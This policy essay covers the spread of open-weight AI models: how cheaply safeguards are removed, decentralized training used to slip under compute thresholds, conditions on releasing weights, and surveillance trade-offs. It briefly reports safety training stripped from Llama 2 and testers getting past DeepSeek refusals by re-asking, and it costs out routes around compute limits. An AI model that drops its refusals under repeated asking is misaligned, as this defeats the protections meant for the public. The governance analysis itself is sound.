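Averages can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a joint US–UK test in July of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model. The most severe outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release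 but well behind the strongest closed US models.

The hardware needed to run a given level of ability also shrinks after publication. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### What it costs to adapt a published model

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by asking again.

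The larger models of 2026 do little to change this. Training a 750-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of a group's own examples, at six operations per parameter per token, would take 4.5 × 10^20 operations, or about 64 hours on one B200 at 40% utilisation. Eight rented chips could finish in a working day for around $260, at $4 an hour each. Mistakes and data would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny next to the $56 million of chip time in a 10^26-operation run.

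Teaching a model a new skill is harder, because someone has to build the exercises. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments. Most small groups couldn't match that effort, but they can use the resulting model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

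### Training over dispersed hardware

A group without a data centre could try to combine many small sites over the internet. In ordinary training, the chips share their updates after every step, and home connections are too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. Later methods also compress the changes by sending only the largest ones, rounded to a few bits.

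The largest run of this kind as of March 2026 was Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues' *Covenant-72B* (2026). Anyone with the right hardware could join, and the participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. The training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the largest known frontier run, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, an exam-style test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 from 2023.

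Each participant was supposed to have at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared. By contrast, *Agora* (2026) describes a run that relied mostly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model at 63% of a data centre's efficiency, but the run was only about an eighteenth as large as Covenant-72B. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of chip tracking excludes consumer cards, so such a run could avoid the controls they consider strongest.

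Epoch AI found that dispersed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But Epoch AI doubts that dispersed projects can find enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed.

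The gap is less reassuring given Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size is only about 210 times as large as Covenant-72B's, and dispersed projects growing 20-fold a year would reach it around the end of 2027. They would still need Anthropic's methods to get a comparable model.

### Evading a threshold with small sites

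A developer could also spread its training across several sites to avoid a legal limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cheapest way to do this using sites that are each no faster than 16 H100s, ordinary internet connections and up to two years. The last column gives the size of an efficient run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

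| Limit evaded | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Dispersed training could therefore seriously undermine a limit of 10^24, but it is a very poor way to get around a limit of 10^26. The copies of the model diverge as the number of sites grows, and each site has too little memory for a big model, so the developer has to train a small one for much longer than is efficient. A developer that could rent chips openly would get the same result as the $3.8 billion project for about $12 million.

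Rahman would require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory as well as fast ones. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but can have three times the memory, which makes them a better choice for evasion. A memory limit would force an evader to use more sites or a smaller model.

Dispersed training is much more efficient with larger sites, so it helps a state more than a group of hobbyists. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across multiple data centres. A state could do the same with a few dozen hidden sites, each with 1,000 chips and drawing about as much power as a hospital. It would still have to obtain the chips, so tracking them remains useful.

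### Ideas and people that move

DiLoCo shows how fast a published training method can spread. The start-up Prime Intellect used it in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across several continents, and Covenant-72B built on it in 2026. Rahman's simulator assumed that developers could compress their updates 16-fold, but Rahman raised this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B achieved more than 146-fold. Estimates of what evaders can do may therefore be out of date within months.

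There is less evidence about AI groups that move abroad to escape safety rules, partly because there are few strict rules to escape. Bitcoin mining offers a comparison. When China banned mining in 2021, its measured share of the world total fell from almost half in April to zero in July. Some miners moved abroad within months, and the United States became the largest centre. By September, covert miners had brought China's share back to about a fifth.

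A group that wants to train a frontier model needs a country with enough chips, and export licences can stop it from finding one. But if the group only wants to run a published model, it can move almost anywhere. Governments can solve this problem only by agreeing on common rules, and even then a single country could shelter the group.

### Conditions on releasing weights

The most useful time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that an open-weight developer will sometimes wait, but two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software.

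A stronger rule would require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since users will remove them, and to publish it only if it is safe in that state. US policy currently does nearly the opposite. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary federal review. Nobody can withdraw these models once they are released, whereas a company can withdraw the closed models that the government does review.

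Limits on closed models can make this worse. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) describes growing business interest in open models after the government restricted access to the best closed ones.

Any US licensing rule could also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into a licence. These protections might be a quick decision by officials and prompt review by a court, following the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship.

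American law cannot stop Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing models in China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if they apply at the right points. Chips are one such point, because a state can block their export but cannot take back model weights once they are published. The Chinese government could directly require developers to delay releases, and would have its own reasons to do so if open models made attacks on Chinese companies cheaper.

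### Duties on hosting sites and cloud firms

A government could order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model or check who downloads it. That would stop casual users but not determined ones. In February 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta's takedown requests did not stop the weights from circulating. Rules for hosting sites are more useful before a release, for example if a site must hold back a new frontier model until its developer supplies test results.

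A customer can get round cloud firms' identity checks by splitting a large run among several firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and describes the practice as difficult to detect unless the firms share information. A confidential register run by a regulator would let officials add up a customer's rentals across firms without showing competitors each other's business. The register would not catch a group that runs an adapted model on eight chips, because that looks like ordinary use.

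### Norms and limits on publishing methods

Scientists have sometimes paused research without being legally required to. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and researchers largely observed it until they had agreed on safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and public funders could enforce the rules that followed.

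Norms of restraint have a weaker record in AI. OpenAI withheld its largest GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse. By August, two graduate students had built a similar model with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A norm can delay publication, but if the work is cheap, one person who disagrees can end the delay.

Governments could go further and review papers before publication, a mechanism Scher considers for organisations doing high-risk research. An attempt in biology shows how hard this is. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that made bird flu spread between mammals. The board changed its mind within months, and both papers appeared in full.

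MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into training across scattered sites. A narrow limit like this would do less damage to science than a broad one. But it would silence groups that publish openly before it stopped any that work in secret, and investigators would lose papers that help them learn what groups can do.

### Using the time before abilities spread

If open models trail by four to seven months, defenders with access to the best closed models have about that long to prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners first for this reason, and OpenAI has a similar programme. In July 2026, the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

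How much this helps depends on how fast people install updates. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers get an update each month, 6% are still exposed after four months and less than 1% after seven. If it takes three months to update half of them, 40% are still exposed after four months and 20% after seven. A lag that gives a well-run technology company ample time is therefore far too short for many hospitals.

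Some evidence suggests that AI helps defenders. Axios reports that Z.ai's models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, by the company's own count. But attackers can still exploit a flaw after defenders find it. In the Firefox attacks, the developers had published their fixes before users received the update, so GLM-5.3 could work out the flaws from the repairs. Software makers can reduce this danger immediately by shipping security fixes as soon as they publish them, or by keeping the fixes private until the update ships.

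Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism or toxin. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins often got past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is good evidence that early testing can improve a defence, though not every supplier screens its orders.

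Other biological defences take longer to prepare than the lag. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine arrived almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, even with enormous funding. Governments would therefore need to have protective masks, better ventilation and spare vaccine capacity in place before a dangerous model appeared.

### The dispute over open weights

Open weights let users keep their data private, adapt a model and rely on it without worrying that the provider will withdraw it. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings without the developer's permission, which METR and other evaluators need for closed models. Open models also put downward pressure on prices and give countries without a leading developer an alternative to depending on a foreign company. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would mean for this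 digital sovereignty, and whether anyone could implement one.

The sharpest disagreement is about defence. During the OpenAI attack, safeguards on US frontier models prevented Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety advocate Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

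Most of the advantages of open-weight models do not require the most dangerous abilities. A company that wants to process data privately can usually manage with a model some months behind the frontier, and trusted defenders can get early access to a stronger one. This supports publishing weights openly by default, but delaying or refusing release for models that fail specific tests. Since nobody can reverse a release, the developer should have to supply evidence that the model is safe.

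### Surveillance and the "vulnerable world"

If dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to build, governments might have to watch everyone who could build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this problem in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

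Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to use one, a few people would. He argued that such a world could survive only with very effective preventive policing, and with global governance for dangers from states. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device that sent video and sound to AI monitors, which would alert human officers to anything suspicious. He did not recommend building this now, and acknowledged that a despot could abuse it.

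Critics think extreme surveillance could be as harmful as the disasters it is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008 that a worldwide totalitarian state might last indefinitely, because no rival would remain to expose its failures. The philosopher Émile Torres has attacked Bostrom's argument for making such surveillance seem justifiable. David Manheim argued in 2020 that civilisation may be more at risk from its own growing complexity than from a single black ball. Monitoring individuals would do little to reduce the risk from complexity.

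False alarms are a practical objection to this kind of monitoring. Suppose a government watches a million people with suitable skills and hardware, ten of whom are planning a catastrophe. A system that catches 99% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag about 10 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. Investigators could check about 1,010 people, but the system would also have to read the private work of everyone else.

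AI does not yet require such broad surveillance, because a few companies make the chips and a few dozen developers release strong models. Officials can monitor those companies and developers without watching ordinary researchers, and can screen DNA orders without reading anybody's messages. Bostrom's argument would become much stronger if somebody published a model that could automate AI research or design a pandemic virus, because governments would then have to control every small cluster able to run it. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a good reason to support strict conditions on releasing the few models with such capabilities.
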